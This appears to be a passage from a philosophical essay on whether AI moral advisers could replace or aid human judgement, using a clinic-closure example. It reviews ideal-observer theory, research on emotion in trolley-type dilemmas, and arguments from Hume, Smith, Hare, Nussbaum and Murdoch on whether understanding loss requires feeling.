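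If the user is a strict utilitarian, the system ranks the options by expected utility alone. For other users, it weighs expected utility against their other principles, such as keeping promises, before ranking the options.

Giubilini and Savulescu also propose that a group of moral experts install filters that apply to every user. The software might, for example, never advise killing or stealing. They accept that killing is sometimes right, as when someone is about to blow up a building, but they think such cases are rare and that it is enough to warn users that the software cannot advise on them. An adviser with this filter could not advise on whether to push a man off a footbridge. It could presumably still advise on closing clinics and allocating livers, although people also die as a result of those choices. But the filter would then have to classify closing a clinic as something other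 than killing, which requires a moral theory such as the doctrine of double effect.

The result keeps about half of Firth's observer.

| Firth's property | In the artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | Dropped: it gathers only what the user's values make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Kept in part: it uses the relevant information together, but does not picture the outcomes |
| Disinterested | Kept, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
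| Dispassionate | Kept |
| Consistent | Kept: the same values and facts produce the same advice |
| Normal in other respects | Dropped: only the person using it is a normal human being |

The proposal also drops Firth's absolutism, the view that the meaning of a moral statement does not vary with the speaker. This adviser's statements all depend on the user's principles.

Morality may still need emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu describe four functions of emotions, and claim that the software would perform the first two more reliably. These are standing in for calculations that we have no time to make, and drawing our attention to morally important features of a situation. Emotions may also be necessary for endorsing a judgement, if approval is a feeling, and Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the software cannot replace emotions in this role. For the fourth function, moving people to act,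 they suggest only aids, such as sensors that would warn a user when low blood sugar might be making her aggressive.

They add that the adviser could encourage empathy with personal stories, media or games. An official who had read the forecasts might then watch an interview with a patient from the valley. This would supply some of the missing imagination but also bring back the problem of the single vivid letter, because the software would have to choose whose interview she saw.

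### Whose weights, and are they stable?

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can write the filters without favouring some moral principles over others. A filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses. One against all violence could block advice to tackle an armed attacker. They also doubt that exceptions are rare, since people's values conflict every day.

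Giubilini and Savulescu fairly reply that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life without first agreeing on the foundations of ethics. This reply works for a few basic prohibitions, but it helps less with the clinics, where either closure would pass the filters and people disagree about how much each loss counts.

One of their own examples of the technology, IBM's Watson, shows how much this can matter. Doctors could consult Watson about diagnosis and treatment. According to Liu and colleagues, it recommended cancer treatments by a single criterion, the longest disease-free survival, and so could not take account of what individual patients valued. A patient might well accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects. IBM shelved the project in 2020, and its problems also included unsafe recommendations.

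Letting users supply the weights instead requires them to have stable values, and Liu and colleagues' main objection to the proposal is that people do not have them. On the psychological account they favour, one system in the brain attaches learned values directly to actions, while another estimates an action's value from its likely outcomes. How far each system controls a judgement varies with experience, time and the complexity of the task, so there is no moment at which a user is free of bias and can enter her true values. Her values may also change after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, and she may act on outdated advice before she notices.

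*Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) describes a famous experiment in which wording changed people's choices. A disease threatens 600 people. Offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, participants preferred the certain option. When the experimenters described the same certain option as 400 deaths, participants preferred the gamble. A system that asked an official to make this choice would therefore record her as cautious or as a gambler, depending on the wording.

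An obvious reply is that an adviser is useful precisely because people are inconsistent in this way. Liu and colleagues answer that people need to be flexible to cope with new situations, and that no objective standard makes one way of representing a situation better than another. They seem right about part of the variation. An official who changes her mind after visiting a village that lost its clinic may have learned something. But if she changes it because the memo says "deaths" where it used to say "survivors", she has no new information, and it would help her to know that the wording changed her mind.

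The objection that people's values are unstable is strong against software that asks for a user's values once and applies them for ever, but weaker against software that asks in several ways and shows her where her answers conflict. It also matters less for public bodies. The weights in the liver scheme stay the same from one offer to the next until a committee changes them. The committee members' values are unstable too, but so are those of officials who decide without any adviser, so this instability is hardly a reason to prefer unaided judgement.

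### Inherited distortions

Giubilini and Savulescu mostly had in mind software that applies principles people give it. Language models instead learn from human writing, and researchers have measured biases in their answers. Any system that learns from human judgements may also learn the distortions in those judgements.

Combining many people's judgements removes some distortions. If one official is irritable on Monday and another on Thursday, their errors will tend to cancel out. But if nearly all of them feel more for a child than for an old man, the average will keep that preference. Whether the preference is a distortion depends on what the right weights are. Liu and colleagues object that the proposal leaves unclear what the training data would be. A hospital could use the past decisions of its clinical ethicists, but the advice would be only as good as those decisions. Liu and colleagues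 also doubt that an adviser for the police could learn to treat Black citizens ethically from the history of policing.

Defenders of the third premise can reply that some systems learn from outcomes rather than judgements. The liver models learned from records of how long patients lived. Pity for a patient doesn't change the date of death, although doctors' past decisions did affect who received which treatment. Bias is also easier to find in a machine than in an official. The authority can change one detail of a case, such as a patient's age, and run the system again, whereas an official would remember the first version while reading the second. The premise is therefore fairly secure for forecasts, but for weights it is secure only if somebody has tested the particular system.

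Liu and colleagues think an adviser is more feasible in medicine than in life generally. Hospitals have large stores of patient records, ethicists who could help design the adviser, and a widely taught framework of four principles: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. But the doctor receiving the advice would still have ordinary biases. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's willingness to act on an AI system's verdict depended on whether it fitted their existing moral and political intuitions. A system that learned from those reactions could end up recommending whatever its users already wanted.

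Asking AI for moral advice also raises an old sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. We need a standard to tell good advice from bad, but if we already have one, the advice seems redundant. Advice can still be useful, though, because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to find it. An official who would never have thought of moving the valley clinic into the school on Saturdays may see at once that this is better than either closure. That ability helps much less when every option hurts somebody and the officials disagree about which is worst.

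### What would make a recommendation correct

There is no answer key for closures, and what would count as a correct recommendation depends partly on what moral claims are about.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and that a correct recommendation matches those facts. Klincewicz and Frank compare an adviser built on this assumption to a moral microscope, which might reveal truths that we cannot see unaided. They worry that when its advice conflicts with ordinary moral norms, we have no agreed method for telling whether the conflict is a discovery or a fault in the machine. If the system gives a liver to the wrong patient, we may be worse off than if we had not used it.

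A realist could begin with easy cases, and reject any system that approves of killing a healthy visitor for his organs. But passing easy cases proves little about hard ones. The utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin rules all favour a change that benefits everybody, so a system that approves of such a change hasn't shown which rule to trust when somebody has to lose. Some realists hold that ethics can proceed as science does, by adjusting general principles and other beliefs until they fit together. An adviser could help by pointing out where they clash. But beliefs that fit together can still be false, and moral theories are much harder to test by experiment than theories about molecules.

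If relativism is true, a recommendation is correct relative to the principles of a person or a group. This suits conditional advice very well, although Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism as a theory and treat it as a practical starting point. The adviser can still make mistakes, because it can misapply its principles, and other people can check whether it has. But suppose most people in the town believe in helping the greatest number, and most in the valley believe in helping the sickest first. Two advisers could recommend opposite closures and both be correct, but the authority can carry out only one of them.

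Klincewicz and Frank make a related complaint about anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of human minds. They compare an adviser built on that view to an automated food critic with sophisticated opinions on matters of taste, and doubt that anyone would have a reason to follow it, except on empirical information. That exception is large in the case of the clinics, since much of the argument between town and valley is likely to be about buses and waiting times.

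Sentimentalism may not rule out an adviser without feelings. On one version, moral value depends on how people respond. Campbell gives the general formula: x is morally valuable if and only if, and because, x elicits response R from S. The right closure would be the one that suitably placed people would approve of, where "suitably placed" might mean well informed and impartial. A system without feelings cannot be one of those people, but it might be able to predict what they would approve of.

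Kawall's earlier paper *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) supports this possibility, though he was thinking of human predictors. He argues that we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation, so we may be able to predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its standpoint. Our methods need only be reliable, not certain. Linda Zagzebski had objected that we can guess such an observer's response only to the extent that we can approach its standpoint, at least in imagination. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubted that we could even begin to anticipate its reactions. Kawall replies that knowledgeable people of good character can usually anticipate them, and can also learn from moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for homeless people in New York. An AI system has no good character to draw on, but it could learn from the recorded judgements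 of people who have one.

The comparison with bats has a weakness, because a zoologist can release a moth and see what the bat does, but nobody has an ideal observer to study. A system can learn only from actual people, none of them omnipercipient, so it would have to extrapolate. The authority could test part of the extrapolation by picking a hundred people at random who use neither clinic, giving them a fortnight to study the figures and talk to patients in both places, and then asking them which clinic should close. If a system using only the records had predicted the verdicts of several such panels before they met, that would be good evidence that it can predict informed human responses without having such responses itself. If it did well with panels that saw only the figures but badly with panels that also met patients, the meetings would have added something that the records lack.

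Accurate predictions would not settle whose responses count. The S in Campbell's formula could be Firth's dispassionate observer, Campbell's benevolent one or the virtuous one that Kawall discusses, and these observers might disagree about the clinics. Campbell's observer cares only about welfare, and his theory ends up as a form of utilitarianism. A virtuous observer might refuse to break a promise to the valley. Choosing the observer is much like choosing a welfare function, and it cannot be settled by data about how people react. Suitably placed people might also disagree. If a panel split 60 to 40 after its visits, a system that reported only the majority's view would not show how close the decision was.

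Kawall also insists that people are not "mere moral thermometers", because they can usually explain their reactions. They can say, for instance, that an ideal observer would react badly to a case because it involves torture. A predictive system might be only a thermometer. It could forecast every panel's verdict correctly without providing a reason that the authority could give the patients who lose their clinic.

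## What emotion does when people judge a sacrifice

Giubilini and Savulescu's premise that emotion distorts moral judgement is partly a claim about psychology, and psychologists have tested claims like it for 25 years, mostly with sacrificial dilemmas. The results allow two readings. On the alarm reading, emotion is a quick reaction against certain kinds of harm that stops people from working out what would do the most good, so they would judge better without it. On the perception reading, emotion is part of how people understand a harm. Someone who lacks it may choose the best total outcome more often, but only because they barely register the victim's loss. An official who feels no unease about closing the valley clinic could fit either reading.

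### Brain scans and the dual-process theory

The distinction between means and side effects does not fully explain why people treat the switch and the footbridge differently. Most people also accept turning the trolley onto a loop of track where one person's body will stop it, although that uses him as a means. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* that people treat the switch and the footbridge differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

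The researchers used 60 dilemmas. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" cases, such as the footbridge or taking one person's organs to give to five others, and "impersonal" cases, such as the switch or keeping the money from a lost wallet. The rest, such as whether to travel by bus or train, were not moral questions. In each of two experiments, nine people answered all 60 in a brain scanner. The personal cases produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory.

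In the personal cases, people also took longer to approve of the harm than to reject it. The researchers had predicted this delay because people would have to overcome an emotional reaction before approving. But McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the delay came from a few dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly, and that it disappeared when those were removed. The remaining evidence is the brain scans, and activity in an emotional area could be a result of judging an act wrong rather than a cause.

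Greene's group later developed a dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which automatic emotional reactions favour the deontological answer, slower, more controlled reasoning favours the utilitarian one, and the two can compete. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) supported this with further scans, which showed a role for areas linked to abstract reasoning and self-control. Some behavioural evidence also fits the theory. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes earlier findings that people with more working memory give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and that a distracting second task slows utilitarian answers but not non-utilitarian ones.

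The basic pattern is well supported. Bago and colleagues (2022) put trolley cases to 27,502 people in 45 countries, and in every cultural region people objected more to a sacrifice that required bodily force. The theory is less secure. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* argues that its supporters rely on intuition to decide when the emotional process should be active, and that calling action "utilitarian" and inaction "deontological" builds the theory into the data. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* makes a similar criticism of the standard cases, since someone who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing or may just prefer to do nothing.

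Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so even if they are right that emotion leads people to refuse to push, people may be right to refuse. Their list of impersonal cases also includes voting for a policy that will probably cause more deaths than the alternatives. By their classification, closing a clinic is therefore a decision in which emotion plays a smaller part.

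### Patients who have lost social emotions

Brain damage gives better evidence about causes, because the emotional loss comes before the judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients who had suffered damage as adults to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for emotion. Their intelligence was generally intact, but their bodies reacted abnormally weakly to disturbing pictures. A psychologist who did not know the hypothesis judged five of the six severely impaired in their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

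Everyone answered 50 questions, of which 18 were non-moral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. The three groups' answers did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal questions. On the personal questions, patients with ventromedial damage had odds of approving the harm (yes answers divided by no answers) that were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other patients.

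The researchers then divided the personal cases by how much the comparison groups agreed. In eight "low-conflict" cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of raising it, almost nobody in those groups approved, and none of the six patients did. The whole difference came from the 13 "high-conflict" cases, such as smothering a baby to save several other people. In each of these, a larger share of the patients approved than of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know the ordinary rules, such as that one should not hurt people and that saving more lives is better, and so answer like everyone else when only one rule applies. On their account, the patients lack the feeling that normally leads people to reject the harm when two rules conflict.

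Six patients is a very small group, although Ciaramelli and colleagues reported similar results from different patients in the same year. It is also unclear what the damage does. Patients like these reject unfair offers of money more often than other people, apparently out of anger, so they have not simply lost their emotions. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) propose that the area helps to regulate emotion. If so, the patients may have feelings that they cannot use properly when making the decision.

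The low-conflict answers favour the alarm reading, because the patients could still recognise a pointless harm. But these cases were so easy that the patients could have answered them with a memorised rule. Using a different kind of question, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that patients with this damage were unusually lenient towards people who tried to harm someone and failed. Defenders of the perception reading can say that the patients knew about the intention but could not see what was so bad about it. However, someone who judged only by outcomes would be lenient too, since nobody got hurt.

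Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining detailed scenes, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) report that patients with this damage approved of sacrifices significantly less often than healthy people. Skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal in the patients, who said they had decided by emotional instinct. The healthy participants also disliked the thought of harming someone, but they described picturing the consequences and weighing the benefits too. The patients would answer this way if nothing corrected their emotional reaction. The study also suggests that people need imagination to grasp the losses they could prevent as well as the one they would cause.

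Dementia offers another comparison, but a less precise one, because it damages several abilities at once. According to *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, the patients who minded harming others least also had less empathic concern and were worse at taking other people's perspectives. Their aversion to harm was unrelated to executive function, which includes planning and self-control. The perception reading predicts that concern for others and understanding of them would decline together, but these correlations cannot show whether losing one causes the loss of the other.

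### Callousness and concern for the greater good

In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) asked what sort of healthy person gives utilitarian answers. They gave 208 students 14 dilemmas resembling the footbridge case, and personality questionnaires with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". Utilitarian answers correlated at .38 with psychopathic traits, .35 with Machiavellianism (being cynical and manipulative) and .21 with the feeling that life is meaningless. All three correlations remained after controlling for sex and for the wish to make a good impression.

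Bartels and Pizarro infer that people can reach a utilitarian answer by reasoning carefully or by not minding killing much. Some psychologists had treated utilitarian answers as correct and the others as errors, which would make the most callous students the best moral judges. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, defends utilitarianism against this inference. He has a point, since an answer can be right even when a bad person gives it for a bad reason. But Bartels and Pizarro's finding still shows that a utilitarian answer is poor evidence of good judgement.

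The size of the link is in doubt. A correlation of .38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation between people, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a later meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. It is also unclear whether weaker bodily responses explain the link. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits* confirmed that people with more of these traits gave more utilitarian answers, but found that weaker bodily responses did not account for it.

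Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found no sign that people who endorse sacrifices are more impartial in other ways. They should be if emotion merely blocks a better calculation and these people have overcome it. But they were no more willing to give money to the poor in other countries or to reject favouritism towards compatriots. They also identified less with humanity as a whole, had more egocentric attitudes and were more lenient about clear wrongdoing. Controlling for antisocial tendencies did not reveal any greater impartiality. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that ordinary people approve of a sacrifice more readily when they stand to gain from it, and that their judgement also depends on whether the victim is a foreigner or a compatriot.

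People who give a kidney to a stranger are about as impartial as people get. According to research that Kahane and colleagues cite in their later paper, these donors have more empathic concern than other people and are better at recognising fear in a face. People with psychopathic traits tend to be worse at recognising it. This fits the perception reading well, but the donors chose a loss for themselves, and the research does not show how they would choose between two other people.

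Counting utilitarian answers cannot distinguish a person who cares more about outcomes from one who cares less about harm. Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted a method called process dissociation to separate them. They pair each dilemma in which harm does the most good with a similar one in which it does not. Their model assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U and that, when outcomes do not decide the matter, the person rejects harm with probability D. The chances of rejecting the harm are then:

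- when it does not do the most good: U + (1 − U)D
- when it does: (1 − U)D

Suppose Ann rejects 90 per cent of the harms that don't do the most good and 50 per cent of those that do. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U = 0.4, and dividing 0.5 by 1 − U, or 0.6, gives D = 0.83. Ben rejects 50 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, so his U is also 0.4, but his D is only 0.17. On an ordinary test, Ben would look far more utilitarian, with 90 per cent utilitarian answers against Ann's 50. But he gives outcomes no more attention than she does, and he accepts five times as many of the harms that don't do the most good.

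This is the closest to a direct test of the two readings. If emotion only blocks a calculation, people who feel less should accept more of the useful harms and still reject the rest. If emotion helps people to perceive harm, people who feel less should be more tolerant of both kinds. When Conway and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the claims of Kahane's group, antisocial traits were associated with a lower D but not with a higher U, as in Ben's case. Conway and colleagues also defended the dilemmas, because philosophers who called themselves consequentialists were especially likely to endorse the sacrifices. The personality evidence therefore favours the perception reading, while the low-conflict answers of the brain-damaged patients tend to support the blocking reading. But personality studies cannot show that the missing emotion *caused* the tolerance of harm, because callous people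 may differ from others in many ways.

### Aversion to the act

Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge may be appalled by what would happen to him, or by the act of pushing. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these reactions by removing the harm. They asked people to hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he was wearing a pipe under a false trouser leg), smash a rubber hand with a rock, fire a disabled gun in his face, draw a rubber knife across his throat and smack a realistic baby doll against a table. Participants knew nobody would get hurt. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third performed harmless actions that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

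Cushman and colleagues measured resistance to blood flow, which increases when stress narrows the blood vessels. In the minute before the action, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform a pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in those with a harmless task. The gap between performing and watching suggests that people were reacting to more than the victim's imagined suffering. The researchers suggest that people learn an aversion to harmful actions through empathy in childhood, as they see others cry when hit, and that the movement alone can later trigger it.

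The experiment had no usable bodily measurements for 33 of its 108 recruits because of faulty equipment, mistakes or implausible readings. Pointing a gun at a stranger's face is also much odder than cutting a cardboard loaf, and awkwardness may have added to the stress. An earlier experiment in the same paper linked these reactions to moral judgement. People whose blood vessels narrowed more during difficult mental arithmetic gave lower ratings to pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat (a correlation of −.31). But only 51 of 108 recruits had usable data, and their yes-or-no answers showed no such link.

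This is the best evidence for the alarm reading, because the participants' bodies reacted to a harm they knew was not real. The reaction can also be absent when the harm is real. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order has real victims but involves none of the movements that people associate with hurting someone. The same is true of signing an order to close a clinic. So an AI adviser without the alarm may be missing something that human officials hardly feel either when they make such decisions.

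### Choices with real victims

In nearly all of this research, people only imagine a sacrifice. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students a choice they believed was real. Each student saw two cages wired to a machine, with five mice in one and a single mouse in the other. After 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the choice, and they were twice as likely to say they would leave the single mouse alone.

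The 192 students had answered ten ordinary dilemmas a week or two before. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the experiment measured choices, not moral judgements. The ten dilemmas had asked how appropriate an action was, not what the students would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, for example, psychopathic traits predicted what people said they would do, but not what they thought acceptable. Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that hypothetical judgements cannot replace the study of real decisions, but argued that Bostyn's team had overlooked evidence in its own data, and that trolley cases are better at revealing how people think than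 at predicting what they will do.

*Beyond Hypotheticals* describes a later experiment in which 438 participants decided whether to let two people working with the researchers receive a real, painful shock, or to shock a third person instead. This time the hypothetical answers predicted behaviour moderately well, according to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, another version of the same paper. Physical closeness to the victim made no significant difference, which fits poorly with a theory that began with the contrast between pushing and pressing a switch. However, a brief shock is much less serious than a death.

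Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly so that the same people would not suffer again. Neither standard label describes this well, because someone who only wanted to minimise the number of shocks would choose the single victim both times, and someone who refused to cause harm would let the two be shocked both times. A prioritarian could justify switching, because people who have already been shocked are worse off and so take priority. Participants also cited avoiding responsibility and the belief that shared suffering is easier to bear.

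### When feeling misleads

Feelings about victims can mislead people, and so can feelings about acts. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic asked people who had just earned five dollars to give some of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43. This pattern, which psychologists call the identified-victim effect, may be much weaker than the original result suggests. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) put the average effect at a correlation of .05, and Maier and colleagues (2023) found no effect when they repeated the experiment with about a thousand people.

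Feeling also tends not to grow with the number of victims. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) asked people how much they would give to save either one panda or four. People offered more for four when dots represented the pandas, but almost the same amount for one or four when they saw appealing photographs. An official moved by a photograph of one valley patient may therefore be moved no more by a photograph of forty.

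The psychologist Paul Bloom builds on findings like these in *Against Empathy* (2016). He argues against affective empathy, which he compares to a spotlight that picks out a few people, often those who resemble us, and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, which closely resembles the problem of scarce care. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third did so when told to stay objective, compared with about three quarters when told to imagine how she felt.

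This is strong evidence that sharing one person's feelings can make an allocation unfair, but it does not show that a judge should feel nothing. Bloom recommends compassion, which is close to empathic concern, guided by reasoning about what would help. The kidney donors seem to have something like this. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* also supports treating empathic concern separately from other aspects of empathy, because it was the only one that predicted people's answers to dilemmas.

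Another finding by Small and her colleagues counts against simply removing the feeling. After learning about the identified-victim effect, people gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions. The lesson weakened their sympathy for one child without creating any for the others. If that sympathy had been blocking a fairer calculation, gifts to the millions should have risen.

It is harder to say who judges correctly when someone knows more about the victim. In *The Human Factor*, people thought about the inner lives of some fictional characters and not others, then decided whether to sacrifice them to save a larger group. They were less likely to sacrifice the characters whose inner lives they had thought about. On the alarm reading, the exercise biased people towards those characters. On the perception reading, it corrected people's neglect of those characters, and they should have thought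 about everyone in the larger group in the same way. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because it doesn't establish how much weight the characters' lives should have had.

### Inferences about a system without feelings

The patients with ventromedial damage are an imperfect model of an AI adviser that knows the rules but has no feelings about them, because they grew up with normal emotions and learned what hurts people, and why it matters, before the damage. *Arrested Development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) studied people who suffered similar damage early in life. They were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, but patients injured as adults were not. Emotion may therefore matter more for acquiring moral judgement than for using it afterwards.

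A system that never had such feelings is like the early patients in that way, but it differs from them in others. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing by people who did have the feelings, which influenced what they wrote. It could object to pushing the man because people usually object, without feeling any alarm itself. It also has no obvious stake in which clinic closes, whereas the early patients went wrong mainly when they stood to gain. So whether a system gives a utilitarian or a deontological answer isn't good evidence about whether it has feelings, and we can't predict its answer just from knowing that it has none.

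The adult patients show that people who have learned the rules can answer easy moral questions normally even with badly damaged social emotions, so a system without feelings could plausibly do the same. The patients differed from other people where the rules conflicted, which is also where an authority is most likely to want advice. In those cases, a system's answer depends on how much weight its training led it to give each rule, and only testing that system can show what those weights are.

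## Whether grasping a loss requires feeling

Researchers can test how much weight a system gives to a two-hour bus journey or a death, but they can't so easily test whether it grasps what it is weighing. A clerk who has memorised the exchange rate can convert pounds into yen without knowing what either currency will buy, and many philosophers suspect that a judge without feelings would weigh people's losses with the same lack of understanding. Firth wanted an observer that pictured every loss vividly and still stayed dispassionate, which is impossible if these philosophers are right.

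### Sympathy from an impartial position

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral judgements come from feeling, and that sympathy carries feelings from one person to another. For example, an official sees a patient's hands tremble and infers that he is afraid. Her idea of his fear then becomes so lively that she feels fear herself. Hume thought that moral judgement also requires a general point of view, which corrects for closeness and self-interest, because people feel more sympathy for a neighbour than for a stranger.

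Adam Smith relied more on imagination. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he held that we cannot feel another person's pain directly, so we imagine ourselves in their situation and notice what we feel there. To judge fairly, he thought, we have to do this as an impartial spectator would, with no stake in the matter.

1. To judge how bad a loss is, one has to know how the person who bears it would reasonably feel about it.
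2. The only way to know this is to imagine being in that person's situation and notice what one feels.
3. A judge without feelings would have nothing to notice.
4. So such a judge cannot tell how bad a loss is.

Hume and Smith both give reasons to doubt the second premise. Hume admits that feelings often resist correction. We go on feeling more for the neighbour, but we learn to say that the stranger's loss is just as bad. Smith describes passing a stranger in deep distress and hearing that the man's father has just died. We may be too busy to feel anything, yet we approve of his grief because experience has taught us that we would share it if we stopped to think. Here a general rule replaces the feeling. A machine could follow the same rule, although nobody could have learned it without first feeling something.

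Smith also knew how weak sympathy can be. He imagines a European who would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would snore through the night after an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those strangers to save his finger. Smith credits this to "reason, principle, conscience", not to fellow-feeling. But in his theory conscience itself grows out of sympathy, so he is probably best read as saying that our standards come from feeling, though we can often apply them without it.

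Imagining oneself in another person's situation can also mislead. David Sackett and George Torrance found in 1978 that kidney patients rated life on dialysis more highly than members of the public did. An official who relied on her own reaction to the thought of dialysis would probably overestimate how bad it is, and would do better to ask the patients.

But asking has limits too. Smith points out that we pity a man who has lost his reason even if he laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. Our sympathy responds to his situation, and someone who only recorded complaints would miss his loss.

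### Hare on being in the other person's place

R. M. Hare thought that logic and full knowledge of the facts would be enough to make people take each other's suffering into account. His argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) has roughly these steps.

1. Someone who fully represents another person's suffering knows what it is like for him, including how much he wants it to stop.
2. Nobody can know this without acquiring an equally strong preference that the suffering should stop if she were in his place, with his wants.
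3. A moral judgement has to apply to every case with the same general features, whoever occupies which place.
4. So anyone who judges morally, with full knowledge, has to give other people's preferences as much weight as her own.

Hare believed that this leads to utilitarianism. The second premise matters here because it implies that a judge's representation of suffering is incomplete if it leaves her indifferent. If an official reads the frightened man's letter and has no preference about whether, in his place, she should be spared the bus journey, Hare would say she has not understood the letter.

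Hare has a good answer to the apparent counterexample of a skilled torturer, who knows exactly how much he is hurting his victim. The torturer needs only to prefer that the pain should stop if *he* were on the rack, and presumably he does. A penitent who thinks he deserves to suffer is a harder case, because he may know exactly how much the pain would hurt and still not want to be spared.

Hare's answer about the torturer also makes his argument less useful to critics of AI advisers. The preference in the second premise is about oneself and involves no compassion. Concern for others enters only with the third premise, which is a claim about logic. None of the premises requires a preference to be felt, and Hare's ideal judge is an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. A critic could still object that it is unclear what it would mean for a computer program to be in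 the place of a man who gets sick on buses. But a male official has a similar problem when he decides about maternity care, and nobody concludes that he cannot learn what a difficult birth is like for the mother.

### Grief as a judgement

Martha Nussbaum ties understanding to emotion more tightly, because she holds that emotions *are* judgements of value. Danielsen and Roeser (2025) explain in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment* that she sees an emotion as a judgement about something that matters to a person's own flourishing and that they do not fully control. Her main example in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) is her grief for her mother. She thinks grieving consists of fully accepting that someone so important has gone for good, so this acceptance is not just a cause of grief. One can build an argument about AI on this account.

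1. To grieve is to accept fully that someone or something of great importance to one's life has gone.
2. So a person who agrees that this has happened, but does not grieve, has not fully accepted it.
3. A system without emotions never grieves.
4. So it never fully recognises a loss.

The second premise is convincing about our own losses. If a widow mentions her husband's death as she might mention a change of address, her friends will say it hasn't sunk in yet. But the official who closes the valley clinic has to recognise a great loss to the patients, not to herself, which is a different judgement. A doctor may feel very little when her third patient of the day dies, but we don't conclude that she fails to understand what the family has lost.

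The theory also has an internal difficulty. Nussbaum denies that any particular bodily feeling, such as a tight chest, is essential to grief. If she is right, a system that made the right judgement in the right way might count as having the emotion even though it felt nothing, and the argument would no longer exclude it. Danielsen and Roeser avoid this problem by adding bodily and motivational elements to her account. They then need to show that understanding a loss requires those elements as well as the judgement.

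### Murdoch's attention to one person

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law noisy and juvenile, but always behaves perfectly towards her. Suspecting that she herself may be snobbish and jealous, she looks again, and gradually comes to see the girl as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Her conduct doesn't change, but Murdoch thinks she has made moral progress through attention, a term Murdoch borrowed from Simone Weil and explained as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

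1. People can choose only on the basis of what they see in a situation.
2. What they see depends on how they describe the people in it, and selfish habits distort these descriptions.
3. Only patient, loving attention to particular people can correct them.
4. So a judge who cannot love has to choose on the basis of a distorted picture.

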